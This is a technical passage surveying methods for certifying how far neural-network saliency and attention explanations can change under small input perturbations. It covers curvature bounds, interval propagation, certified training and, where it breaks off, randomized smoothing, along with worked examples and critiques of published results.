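Wang and Kong tested the bounds on three data sets, using models trained with the six methods compared in the previous section. The models were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The $\ell_\infty$ attack was IFIA with 200 steps, and the $\ell_2$ attack was PGD-20, a 20-step method designed to change predictions. They ran 20 attacks per image, over 10 million in total.

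The plain $\ell_2$ bound did not hold for every attacked attribution. On MNIST, between 1.32 and 6.20 per cent lay outside it, depending on the model. The highest share on Fashion-MNIST was also 6.20 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.42 per cent.

An estimated bound can be far too high for most images and still too low for some, which the averages do not show. For IG-NORM on CIFAR-10, the mean bound was 0.158, about ten times the mean change under attack of 0.015. Yet for the same model, the bound was too low for 0.42 per cent of images.

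No attack exceeded the $\ell_\infty$ bound. The next table adds the bounds to the earlier attack results for IG on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.05:

| Training | Mean change under attack | Bound on change | Mean angle under attack | Bound on angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 0.35 | 0.78 | 15.4° | 38.7° |
| IG-NORM | 0.68 | 1.20 | 16.5° | 31.9° |
| AdvAAT | 1.63 | 2.20 | 11.3° | 26.3° |
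| ART | 1.42 | 2.82 | 12.8° | 64.3° |
| TRADES | 1.18 | 2.22 | 16.0° | 33.5° |
| TRADES with IGR | 1.30 | 2.04 | 17.6° | 26.6° |

AdvAAT and ART look almost equally stable under attack, with measured angles of 11.3° and 12.8°, but their bounds are 26.3° and 64.3°. Most of the gap comes from converting the bound on the change to an angle, which rises steeply as the ratio $T/\|g(x)\|$ approaches 1. ART's bound on the change is only 28 per cent larger, but its attributions are shorter, so its ratio is about 0.90, compared with 0.44 for AdvAAT. The attack may have missed a much larger rotation in the ART model, or the bound may be looser there. ART also had the lowest rank correlation of the six, which is some evidence that its explanations are less stable than the measured angle implies.

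There are also errors in the published numbers. The formula $\xi_{\max}\varepsilon$ doubles when $\varepsilon$ doubles, but the printed Euclidean bounds for all six MNIST models and all six Fashion-MNIST models grow by a factor of only 1.5 between $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. On CIFAR-10, the bounds should grow by a factor of 1.5 between $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, but the printed values grow by a factor of 2.5. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST bounds labelled 0.2 appear to be for $\varepsilon=0.15$, and the CIFAR-10 bounds labelled 0.3 appear to be for $\varepsilon=0.5$. The larger bounds made the CIFAR-10 test at $\varepsilon=0.3$ easier to pass than it should have been.

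### The mean of twenty attacks

To show that the bounds are tight, Wang and Kong report the smallest gap between bound and attack over all the images in a data set:

$$r=\min_i\big(T^{(i)}-\widehat T^{(i)}\big)$$

All the gaps are positive, some as small as 0.0001, and the paper concludes that no perturbed attribution violates the bound. That does not follow, because $\widehat T^{(i)}$ is the mean of the 20 attacks on image $i$ rather than their maximum. If the gap is 0.0001 and one of the 20 runs finished 0.003 below the mean, at least one other run must have exceeded the bound.

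Even the maximum distance in these tests would be weak evidence of how large the Euclidean distance can get under $\ell_\infty$, because IFIA tries to push the original top 100 pixels out of the top 100 (1,000 for CIFAR-10) rather than maximize that distance.

### The correction factor

Because of the failures under $\ell_2$, Wang and Kong multiply the bound by a factor $c\ge1$. They prove that $c\,\xi_{\max}\varepsilon$ is a valid bound if, for every allowed perturbation and every score, the error of the linear approximation is at most $c-1$ times the linear change. No linearity assumption is necessary then. The difficulty is finding such a $c$, since it requires knowing the error everywhere in the neighbourhood. They compute it from one perturbation:

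$$c=\max\left\{1,\ \frac{\|g(x+\varepsilon v_{\max})-g(x)\|_2}{\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Multiplying this out shows what the corrected bound amounts to:

$$c\,\xi_{\max}\varepsilon=\max\big\{\xi_{\max}\varepsilon,\ \|g(x+\varepsilon v_{\max})-g(x)\|_2\big\}$$

The corrected estimate is the larger of the linear estimate and the result of a single attack. It is better than the estimate it replaces, which is too low, but it may also be too low. The derivation is mistaken because Wang and Kong establish a lower bound on the error and then use it as an upper bound.

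The corrected bound held in all the paper's tests, but the size of the correction shows how badly the linear approximation can fail. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and an adversarially trained model, 3.32 per cent of the attacked attributions broke the plain bound, and the correction raised the average bound from 0.159 to 0.522. If only those 3.32 per cent of images needed correcting, their bounds rose by about 11 on average, roughly 70 times the average plain bound.

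### Where the estimate goes wrong

In the sine example, every entry of the margin's Hessian is zero except $-100\sin(100\,x_1)$, which is also zero at the origin. The estimated worst case there is therefore 0 for every $\varepsilon$, although the map can change by 2. The factor $c$ does not help because its denominator is zero.

The origin is a special case, so take $x=(0.001,\,0)$ instead. The curvature there is $100\sin(0.1)\approx9.98$, so for $\varepsilon=0.05$ the estimate is $9.98\times0.05\approx0.50$. A step of 0.05 to the right changes the first score from $\cos(0.1)=0.995$ to $\cos(5.1)=0.378$, which raises the corrected bound to 0.62. A step to the left raises it to 0.81 instead, and the formula does not determine which step to take, since $v_{\max}$ and $-v_{\max}$ are equally valid. Both corrected bounds are far below the real worst case, a change of 1.995 at $x_1=\pi/100$, where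 the first score is −1. In terms of angles, the plain estimate limits the rotation to 27°, but the map can rotate by 127°.

This weakness is inherent in softplus networks. For a single unit, $f(x)=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)$ with $\beta=1000$, the saliency at $x=0.02$ is almost exactly 1 and almost flat, so the estimated change for $\varepsilon=0.05$ is about 0.0000001. But moving to $x=-0.03$ crosses the rounded corner, and the saliency drops from about 1 to about 0. As softplus approximates ReLU more closely, the saliency map becomes flatter at most inputs and changes more sharply at the corners, and a curvature measurement at $x$ does not detect those changes.

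Wang and Kong give three reasons for assuming local linearity: attribution-robust and adversarial training make networks smoother, the perturbations are small compared with the range of pixel values, and other papers make the same assumption. They also measured the error of the linear approximation for IG on CIFAR-10 and found that it was between 0.07 and 0.09, which they call negligible next to the average map length of 3.47.

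The error should be compared with the change that the formula is supposed to bound, not with the length of the map. For pixel changes of up to 4/255 on the same data set, the published bounds lie between 0.075 and 0.12, so an error of 0.07 to 0.09 would be about as large as the bound. For pixel changes of 0.1, where the bounds lie between 0.48 and 0.76, the error matters much less. Training the model to be smoother also helps, but it does not guarantee a limit on curvature. Wang and Kong called local linearity "a weak assumption" in 2023, but a year later they called it strict.

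The size of $H$ is also a practical obstacle, since it has about 22.7 billion entries for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Iterative methods can find $\xi_{\max}$ without storing the matrix, but the usual ones approach it from below, so stopping early lowers the estimate further.

### Curvature over the whole neighbourhood

The calculation becomes sound if one replaces the curvature at $x$ with a limit on the curvature everywhere in the neighbourhood. Suppose $\|H(z)\|\le K$ for every point $z$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The change in the saliency map is the sum of the small changes along the way from $x$ to $x+\delta$, so

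$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2=\Big\|\int_0^1H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt\Big\|_2\le K\varepsilon$$

This holds for every perturbation and does not assume linearity. In the sine example, where the curvature never exceeds 100, it gives the earlier bound of 5, which is sound but vacuous.

Applying the bound $K\varepsilon$ to a real network requires computing $K$. Singla and Feizi (2020) showed how to do this in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, three years before Wang and Kong's paper. They aimed to certify predictions, but $K\varepsilon$ is also a guaranteed bound on how far the saliency map can change.

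They begin with an exact formula for the Hessian of a fully connected network with $L$ layers and a smooth activation function $\sigma$:

$$\nabla^2 f=\sum_{I=1}^{L-1}B_I^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_I\odot\sigma''(z_I)\big)\,B_I$$

Here $z_I$ is the input to the units of layer $I$, $B_I$ is the rate at which $z_I$ changes with the image, and $F_I$ is the rate at which the final score changes with the output of layer $I$. Each layer adds curvature because its activation function bends, and $\sigma''$ measures that bend. The bend contributes more curvature when $F_I$ is large or when $B_I$, which appears twice in the layer's term, is large.

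To get a limit that holds for every image, Singla and Feizi replace each factor with the largest value it could ever take:

$$K=h\sum_{I=1}^{L-1}r_I^2\,\max_j S_{I,j},\qquad r_1=\|W_1\|,\quad r_I=s\,\|W_I\|\,r_{I-1}$$

The constants $s$ and $h$ are the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function, and $W_I$ is the weight matrix of layer $I$. Each $S_{I,j}$ is computed by multiplying the absolute values of the later weights in the same way. The calculation uses only matrix products and norms.

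For $f(x)=2\tanh(2x)$, with $s=1$ and $h\approx0.77$, the recipe gives $K=0.77\times2^2\times2\approx6.2$, which is exactly the largest curvature. Adding a layer, $f(x)=2\tanh(2\tanh(2x))$, gives

$$K=0.77\times(2^2\times4+4^2\times2)\approx37$$

while the true maximum is about 27. The recipe overshoots because it assumes that every unit is at its steepest and its most bent at once. But tanh is steepest at zero, where it doesn't bend at all.

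In a real network, the same overestimate occurs at thousands of units. Singla and Feizi tested MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer and found that the gap between $K$ and the largest curvature on actual test images grew quickly with depth. A larger $K$ shrinks the distance within which their method can certify that a prediction won't change. For ordinarily trained sigmoid networks, this distance averaged 0.485 with two layers, 0.069 with three and 0.0045 with four. On the same networks, the average for CROWN, a method that doesn't use curvature, fell only from 0.284 to 0.195.

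Penalising $K$ during training closes much of the gap. With a small penalty, the average safe distance for the four-layer network rose from 0.0045 to 1.05, while accuracy fell from 98.39 to 97.41 per cent. Unlike the penalties in most attribution-robust training, this one lowers a bound that holds for every possible input, so a low $K$ after training is a proven property of the network, regardless of which attacks have been tried.

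The constant covers IG as well, with one more step. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a black baseline, applying the same reasoning along the line from the baseline gives

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\Big(\frac K2+\max_i|\bar g_i|\Big)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient along the line to the original image. The half appears because the baseline stays fixed, so points near it hardly move.

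ReLU networks have no finite $K$. Softplus networks do, but it can be large. In the single-unit example with $\beta=1000$, $K$ is 250, so the bound on the change in saliency for $\varepsilon=0.05$ is 12.5, although the saliency can never change by more than 1.

### Tighter limits and larger networks

A curvature bound that holds for all images is higher than necessary for one image. Singla and Feizi also tried bounding each unit's curvature over only the values it can reach near a given input. This raised the average safe distance from 0.50 to 0.58 in an ordinarily trained two-layer network but made no significant difference in deeper networks.

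Four years later, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, found a more flexible way to build up the constant. Write $L_u$ for the fastest rate at which a function $u$ can change and $L_{Du}$ for the fastest rate at which its derivative can change. When an inner part $u$ of a network feeds an outer part $w$,

$$L_{D(w\circ u)}\le L_w\,L_{Du}+L_u^2\,L_{Dw}$$

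Applying the rule layer by layer gives $K$ for the whole network. The rule also works for convolutional and residual networks, and it doesn't require a second derivative to exist everywhere.

Entesari and colleagues also fix one of the two points in the comparison at the input $x$, and call the result an anchored constant. This suits attributions because an attack starts from a known image. The anchored constant of the saliency map is the same as the local Lipschitz constant that gave the bound of 3.6 in the sine example, except that it covers perturbations of any size. Anchoring substantially lowered the computed limits on MNIST networks of various depths.

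The largest network had six fully connected layers and 4 million parameters. With a curvature penalty, it reached 62.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than without. The penalty reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 79.95 to 61.15 per cent. When trained ordinarily, neither network had any certified predictions, even at the smallest radius compared, 36/255.

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, bound the Hessian over a chosen region. They find the range of values each unit can take there and use the activation function's largest slope and curvature within that range. They also split each activation function into a straight line and a remainder. The straight parts of successive layers can be multiplied exactly, so only the remainders need worst-case bounds. If the overall bound is too loose, they divide the region into smaller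 boxes and bound each one separately.

Cutting the input region into boxes works well when there are few inputs. For a neural controller that steers a simulated quadrotor using six inputs, the method finished in about six and a half minutes with 0.93 million boxes. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, which is far too many for this method.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, supply what Wang and Kong's estimate lacks, which is a proved limit on how fast the curvature itself can change. Call this limit $L_H$. Their own bound is for a network's output, but the same integration for the saliency map gives

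$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon+\tfrac12L_H\,\varepsilon^2$$

The first term is Wang and Kong's formula and the second covers everything that the linear approximation leaves out. In the sine example, $L_H=100^2=10{,}000$. At $x=(0.001,\,0)$ the different calculations compare as follows:

| | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at the input | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| The same with the factor $c$ | 0.040 or 0.117 | 0.62 or 0.81 |
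| **True worst case** | **0.117** | **1.995** |
| Curvature at the input plus remainder | 0.120 | 13.0 |
| Curvature limit for the whole region | 0.40 | 5.0 |

The bound with a remainder is sound and nearly exact for the small perturbation, but it is looser than the simple limit for the larger one because the remainder grows with $\varepsilon^2$. The two bounds are equal at about $\varepsilon=0.018$, and anyone who has both constants can use the smaller bound.

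Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method on a quadrotor controller with the same layer sizes (6, 32, 32 and 3 units) and only 1,379 weights and biases. Their method used about 120,000 boxes and took 109 seconds, while Sharifi and Fazlyab's used 908,000 boxes and took 320 seconds. At a tighter tolerance, it still needed far fewer boxes but took almost as long, 531 seconds compared with 555.

| Work | Where the limit holds | Largest network tested |
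|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | every input | 4 layers, 1,024 units each, MNIST |
| Entesari and colleagues | every input, or changes measured from $x$ | 6 layers, 4 million parameters, CIFAR-10 |
| Sharifi and Fazlyab | a region around $x$ | 8 layers of 32 units with 2 inputs, and a controller with 6 inputs |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | curvature at $x$ plus a limit on its change | controller with 6 inputs and 1,379 parameters |

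All four papers use curvature to limit a network's output, and none reports how tight the resulting bounds on attributions would be.

Transformers raise a further difficulty, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) gives an upper bound on the curvature of an attention component, including the normalisation step before it, using only the trained weights. On five small trained models, the bound held at all 1,200 sampled points but was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the largest sampled curvature. Sampling can miss the true maximum, so the real excess may be smaller. The normalisation step accounts for little of the excess, since the bound for that step alone was only 13 to 16 times too large. Most of it comes from multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, as in Singla and Feizi's recipe.

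## Bounds that cover every gradient the model can produce

Curvature limits fail for ReLU networks because the gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet. But the jumps have a maximum size because a fixed network has finitely many gradients. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with $n$ units has at most $2^n$ on-off patterns, and all inputs with the same pattern have the same gradient. A small perturbation therefore cannot change a fixed network's saliency map by an arbitrarily large amount, although Sarpong and Commey write that it can for ReLU networks. A real network has too many patterns to check one by one, so Wicker and colleagues instead compute a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the gradient, and these limits hold for all perturbed inputs.

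### From a box of inputs to a box of gradients

The method uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range:

1. Let feature $i$ take any value from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$. The ranges together form a box, which is exactly the set of inputs that an $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. An $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius fits inside it, so the result covers that norm too.
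2. Carry the ranges forward through the layers. A positive weight keeps the lower and upper ends in place and a negative weight swaps them. An increasing activation function such as ReLU only has to be applied to the two ends.
3. Find the range of each unit's slope. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is certainly positive and 0 if it is certainly negative. If the sign is uncertain, the range is $[0,1]$.
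4. Carry the slopes backward through the layers with the chain rule, as in any gradient computation, but with ranges in place of numbers.

The result is a second box, which contains the gradient at every allowed input. A network with two units shows how this works:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Let $f$ be the margin of the winning class, let the input be $(1,\,0.95)$, and let $\varepsilon=0.05$. The margin never drops below 1.8 in the $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood of the input, so the predicted class cannot change there.

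| Quantity | At the input | Range over the box |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1.95 | [1.85, 2.05] |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0.05 | [−0.05, 0.15] |
| Slope of the first unit | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the second unit | 1 | [0, 1] |
| First gradient entry | 0 | [0, 1] |
| Second gradient entry | 2 | [1, 2] |

If $s$ is the slope of the second unit, the gradient is $(1-s,\,1+s)$. Wherever $f$ is differentiable, the gradient is either $(0,2)$, when that unit is on, or $(1,1)$, when it is off. The box $[0,1]\times[1,2]$ is sound because it contains both gradients, but it is not exact because it also contains points such as $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which no input produces. The interval method includes these points because it treats the two entries as independent, although they always add up to 2.

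How much this matters depends on the question. The point of the box farthest from $(0,2)$ is $(1,1)$, so the computed limit on the Euclidean change is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which equals the actual worst case. The box also proves that the first feature never overtakes the second. But the box can't rule out that an attacker could produce the map $(1,2)$, even though both real gradients are one unit away from it.

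The gradient is undefined at the kink, where $x_1=x_2$. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, follow the standard convention of letting the slope of a ReLU at zero take any value from 0 to 1. This adds the line segment from $(0,2)$ to $(1,1)$, which also lies in the box.

### Multiplying matrices of ranges

Steps two and four multiply matrices whose entries may be ranges. Write such a matrix as a centre and a half-width, so that every entry of $A$ lies within $A_r$ of $A_c$, and likewise for $B$. The lemma that Wicker and colleagues use says that every possible product satisfies

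$$A_cB_c-R\;\le\;AB\;\le\;A_cB_c+R,\qquad R=|A_c|B_r+A_r|B_c|+A_rB_r$$

entry by entry. For single numbers, let both $A$ and $B$ range over $[1,3]$. The centres are 2 and the half-widths 1, so the lemma gives $4\pm5$, or $[-1,9]$. The true range is $[1,9]$.

The lemma has slack only when neither range is centred on zero. Wicker and colleagues state instead that it is exact except when one range is centred on zero and the other is not. But for $[-1,1]$ and $[1,3]$, the lemma gives $[-3,3]$, which is exact. The bound is sound in either case. When the weights are fixed, their half-widths are zero and each separate product is exact.

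The lemma allows ranges in both matrices so that the method can also cover changes to the model. If each weight may change by up to a fraction $\gamma$ of its own size, the same calculation bounds every gradient the altered models could produce. This matters because an attacker who tampers with a model can corrupt its explanations for many inputs at once.

### Checking the box against an attack

Suppose the original map is $v$ and the box runs from $v^L$ to $v^U$. To exclude an untargeted attack, take whichever end of each range is farther from $v_i$. This gives the most distant map in the box, so

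$$T=\sqrt{\sum_i\max\big(v_i-v_i^L,\;v_i^U-v_i\big)^2}$$

is an upper bound on the change in the saliency map, with or without the label constraint. For a targeted attack, take the point of the box closest to the attacker's target. If even that point is too far from the target to count as a success, no perturbation of this size can succeed.

Wicker and colleagues measure distance by mean squared error. Their separate recipe for cosine similarity, which divides the smallest dot product in the box by the smallest length, is wrong. In the two-unit example, with $(0,2)$ as the reference map, it gives a lowest cosine of 1, although the reachable map $(1,1)$ has a cosine of 0.71. Dividing by the largest length instead gives 0.45, which is loose but safe here.

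The box covers only the saliency map. A certificate for Integrated Gradients would need boxes that enclose the whole line from the baseline to the input, as well as the perturbed versions of that line.

The method is fast, taking about as much computation as four forward passes, but it requires layers that are linear apart from their activation functions. This includes convolutions but excludes pooling and batch normalisation. The method also assumes that the activation functions are monotonic, so their values at the ends of an input range bound their outputs in the forward pass. The backward pass needs bounds on the slope, which can be largest between the ends. For example, if a sigmoid's input ranges from −2 to 2, its slope is 0.105 at both ends but 0.25 at zero. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) therefore requires separate ranges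 for the activation function and its derivative, and proves that the resulting matrix of ranges contains the network's derivative at every point of the box.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) finds that verifiers that are sound in theory are in general not sound for the deployed network, partly because the order of additions affects the result. The effect on a ReLU gradient could be larger than the rounding error, because if the lower bound on a unit's input is barely above zero, a tiny error can switch the unit off and make the gradient jump.

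### Why the box grows with depth

Put one more layer in front of the two-unit network. It has a single input $u$, which ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, and it computes

$$x_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+u),\qquad x_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.95+u)$$

Both values rise and fall together, so $x_1-x_2$ is always 0.05 and no unit ever switches. The output is $1.9+2u$, so its gradient is 2 everywhere. The interval method keeps only the separate ranges $[0.95,1.05]$ and $[0.90,1.00]$. As before, these ranges allow $x_1-x_2$ to be negative, so the method bounds the gradient with respect to $(x_1,x_2)$ by $[0,1]\times[1,2]$. Adding the two entries by the chain rule gives $[1,3]$. The certificate therefore only limits the change in the gradient to 1, although the true worst-case change is 0.

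Each further layer can lose information in the same way. Wider ranges leave the signs of more units uncertain, which widens the gradient ranges during the backward pass. Wicker and colleagues certified convolutional networks with over half a million parameters but could not get useful bounds for large architectures such as VGG-16.

Linear bound propagation loses less precision than intervals because it keeps linear functions of the input rather than fixed limits. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents it as the main alternative to intervals. In the example, the method would record $x_1$ as $1+u$ and $x_2$ as $0.95+u$, subtract them to get 0.05, and find the exact gradient. Shi and colleagues extended the technique from outputs to gradients. To bound how fast a network's output can change, they compute a lower and an upper limit for every gradient entry. An older recursive method, *RecurJac* (2018),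 is a special case of theirs that uses plain intervals at the difficult steps. Shi and colleagues obtained tighter limits than earlier approximate methods and handled convolutional networks too large for those methods.

When time allows, they also split uncertain units into an "on" case and an "off" case and bound each one separately. In the two-unit network, a single split gives the exact answer, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$. With 100 uncertain units there could be $2^{100}$ cases, so in practice the splitting has to stop early, but the bound is still sound.

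### A radius with no change at all

In the two-unit example, reducing $\varepsilon$ below 0.025 keeps $x_1-x_2$ positive, so the gradient stays at $(0,2)$. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute this kind of radius directly. Around the input, every unit's value $z_j$ is a linear function, so the distance at which that unit would switch is its value divided by the length of its gradient. The smallest of these distances is a certified radius:

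$$r(x)=\min_j\frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2}$$

The example gives a radius of $0.05/\sqrt2\approx0.035$ for $\ell_2$ perturbations. The saliency map can't change at all within $r$. The radius may be smaller than necessary, since neighbouring pieces sometimes have the same gradient, but it is never too large. The method gives no information beyond $r$, whereas the interval box still limits the change there.

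For ordinary networks the radius is tiny. On a four-layer network trained on MNIST, the median was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is smaller than a change of one grey level in one pixel (0.0039). When Lee and colleagues trained the network to keep its units away from their switching points, the median rose to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98 per cent, and to 0.0297 with accuracy at 97 per cent. Even 0.0297 is well below the $\ell_2$ size of changing all 784 pixels by one grey level, which is 0.11.

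They also trained an 18-layer residual network on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, but computing the certificate for the roughly 270,000 input values in each photograph required too much computation. They sampled perturbations instead, which does not guarantee a bound, and found that the median of the largest changes was about 6 per cent lower than with ordinary training.

### Training with the bound

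Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the gradient box to the training loss:

$$\ell(x)+\alpha\sum_i\big(v_i^U-v_i^L\big)$$

Because this penalty overestimates the worst case, a small value proves that the map is stable for that training image. If the penalty reaches zero, the model is linear throughout the box. The method lowers accuracy because a network that is linear around every image can't fit complicated data.

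They tested it on six data sets, with small fully connected or convolutional networks:

| Data set | Task | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above or below $50,000 | none |
| German Credit | good or bad credit rating | none |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 2% for each 0.01 of ε in training |
| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | blood cells | 20% |

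On BloodMNIST, the share of images with a certified explanation rose from 0 to 73 per cent. On the two financial data sets, an attack counted as successful if it pushed gender into the five highest-scored features. Only certified training produced any certificates against such attacks. According to the abstract, certified training is also the only method that yields certificates Wicker and colleagues could verify on all six data sets.

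Heuristic defences did better in a separate comparison with smaller perturbations (0.0125 on MNIST and 0.02 on PneumoniaMNIST), where penalising the length of the gradient produced some certificates, though considerably fewer than certified training. Training for certified predictions also helped, reducing the average width of the gradient ranges on PneumoniaMNIST from 10.2 to 0.026. Wicker and colleagues report that their own training was about 100 times better than that.

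The ordinarily trained network on PneumoniaMNIST resisted the attacks well, yet the method could not certify its explanations, which leaves their true stability unknown.

In the targeted image test, the attacker wants a map with a five-by-five square of ones near one corner and zeros elsewhere. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the certificate covers $\varepsilon=1$, so no image can produce such a map. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the target has a fixed scale. A network whose gradient entries never exceed 0.1 cannot match a square of ones even if its whole explanation moves into the corner. The printed threshold of 0.04 is also odd, because a blank map has a mean squared error of only $25/784\approx0.032$ from the target and would count as a successful attack.

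The untargeted test adjusts for scale by dividing the length of the most distant map in the box by the length of the original, and it accepts any ratio below 2. An exactly reversed map has the same length as the original, so it would pass with a ratio of 1. Dividing the bound $T$ by the length of the original would be more informative, because a ratio below 1 rules out a turn of 90 degrees or more.

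### Certified training for models that take shortcuts

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use gradient boxes to stop models from relying on irrelevant features. In medical photographs, for instance, a coloured patch on the skin may happen to go with benign lesions. A mask $m$ marks such features with 1 and the others with 0, and training penalises the gradient on the masked part, even after perturbations of that part:

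$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

They approximate the maximum by random sampling, by an attack or by interval bounds. The interval version, Cert-R4, succeeds the 2022 training method. Its printed formula bounds how far the gradient can move from its original value, not how large it is. A linear model with a weight of 5 on a masked feature would have a penalty of 0 under that formula, although the objective above is 5.

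Ghitu and colleagues compare the trained models by average $\delta$, the mean width of the certified gradient range over the masked features. This is an upper estimate of how much the gradient can vary over these features, unlike an attack result. It is measured on the gradient's raw scale and leaves out the relevant features.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Best method without Cert-R4 | Cert-R4 |
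|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 497.44 | 2.02 | 0.93 |
| DecoyDERM | 6742.41 | 2892.32 | 1.297 |
| Plant | 4011.40 | 1105.28 | 89.38 |
| ISIC | 0.423 | 0.00167 | 0.901 |

DecoyDERM contains skin images with an artificial patch whose colour reveals the label in the training images but not in the test images. On this dataset, Cert-R4 reduced the average width of the bounds by a factor of about 5,200 and raised average accuracy across groups of images from 50.3 to 78.2 per cent. The model with the more stable explanation was also more accurate here because the model from ordinary training had learned to rely on the patch.

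On ISIC, a collection of real skin photographs, Cert-R4's width was more than twice that of ordinary training. The lowest $\delta$, 0.00167, came from an older method that penalises only the gradient at the original image. That model's widths were almost as small on the relevant features, and its average accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 85.4 for Cert-R4. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that it had become insensitive to the whole image, so a low $\delta$ can simply mean that a model responds to very little.

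A low value on the masked features also does not limit how far the rest of the map can change. On DecoyMNIST, Cert-R4 had an average width of 39.4 on the relevant features, while the sampling version had 6.2. This is expected, because the training deliberately leaves those features unconstrained, but someone reading the full heat map needs a bound on all of it.

Depth is a bigger obstacle to this kind of bound than the number of parameters. Going by the listed layer sizes, the network for Plant, a set of microscope images of leaves, has about 178 million parameters, nearly all in one layer. Accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of layers, and they give no Cert-R4 results for the two pretrained models in the study, ResNet-18 and the language model BERT.

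### Explanations from the forward pass

Some explanations need no gradient, so their certificates avoid the backward pass and the slack it adds. A class activation map is a weighted sum of the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, certify its $k$ highest-scored pixels with an algorithm named CORGI. It computes a lower limit $L_i$ and an upper limit $U_i$ for every pixel of the map and checks whether

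$$\min_{i\in\text{top }k}L_i\;\ge\;\max_{i\notin\text{top }k}U_i$$

If a perturbation size passes the check, the same $k$ pixels rank highest for every perturbation of that size, though their order may change. A binary search then looks for the largest size that passes. A relaxed version allows the original top $k$ pixels to drop a few places in the ranking.

Gu and colleagues ran the test on German traffic signs, using a network with four convolutional layers. For 100 "priority road" and 100 "no entry" signs, they compared the certified radius with the smallest perturbation at which IFIA changed the top 15 pixels. The median perturbation was 4.7 times the certified radius for priority signs and 5.0 times for no-entry signs. These medians leave out nine signs with ratios above 20, so the medians for all the signs are slightly higher.

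The certified radii are very small. The radius for one no-entry sign was 0.0009 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a grey level. The radii for explanations were almost always smaller than the certified radius for the prediction on the same image. Each image took about a minute, and Gu and colleagues say that the method works well only on small networks.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues work with much larger models but certify a different kind of explanation, attention patterns. Their models are versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They ask, for example, whether a given attention head keeps attending most to the same word when the numerical representation of the text changes slightly.

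Their sets keep track of relationships that plain intervals lose, such as the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. This can determine which word ranks first. Suppose three words have weights in the ranges $[0.5,0.7]$, $[0.3,0.5]$ and $[0.2,0.4]$. If we treat the ranges separately, the second word could tie with the first at 0.5. But the lower ends already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first word stays ahead.

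Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated names. With perturbations of 0.0005, they certified one head's top word in all 60 test sentences and the other's in only one. These perturbations are far smaller than any change of wording. By their calibration, even 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word.

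The guarantee is weaker in deeper layers. The descriptions of the sets grow with each layer until computing them becomes intractable, so Zhang and colleagues approximate all the earlier layers by a single linear function. They estimate the error of this approximation from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They use this estimate instead of a provable limit on the error because it is tighter. They describe all their certificates as sound and report that attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, but the sampled error can be too small, as can the correction factor in Wang and Kong's estimate. On the larger model, the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases, while attacks found no change in 90.9 per cent. It took about 45 minutes per sample.

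## Certificates for attributions averaged over random noise

Interval bounds get looser with every layer because they track ranges of values through the whole network. Randomized smoothing avoids this by replacing an attribution with its average over many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. This average can't change quickly as the input changes, whatever the network's structure. However, the guarantee applies only to the averaged attribution, and the original may be as unstable as before.

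### Why an average changes slowly

In the sine example, the saliency map is $(\cos(100\,x_1),\;0.5)$. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and average the maps. The second entry stays at 0.5, and the first becomes

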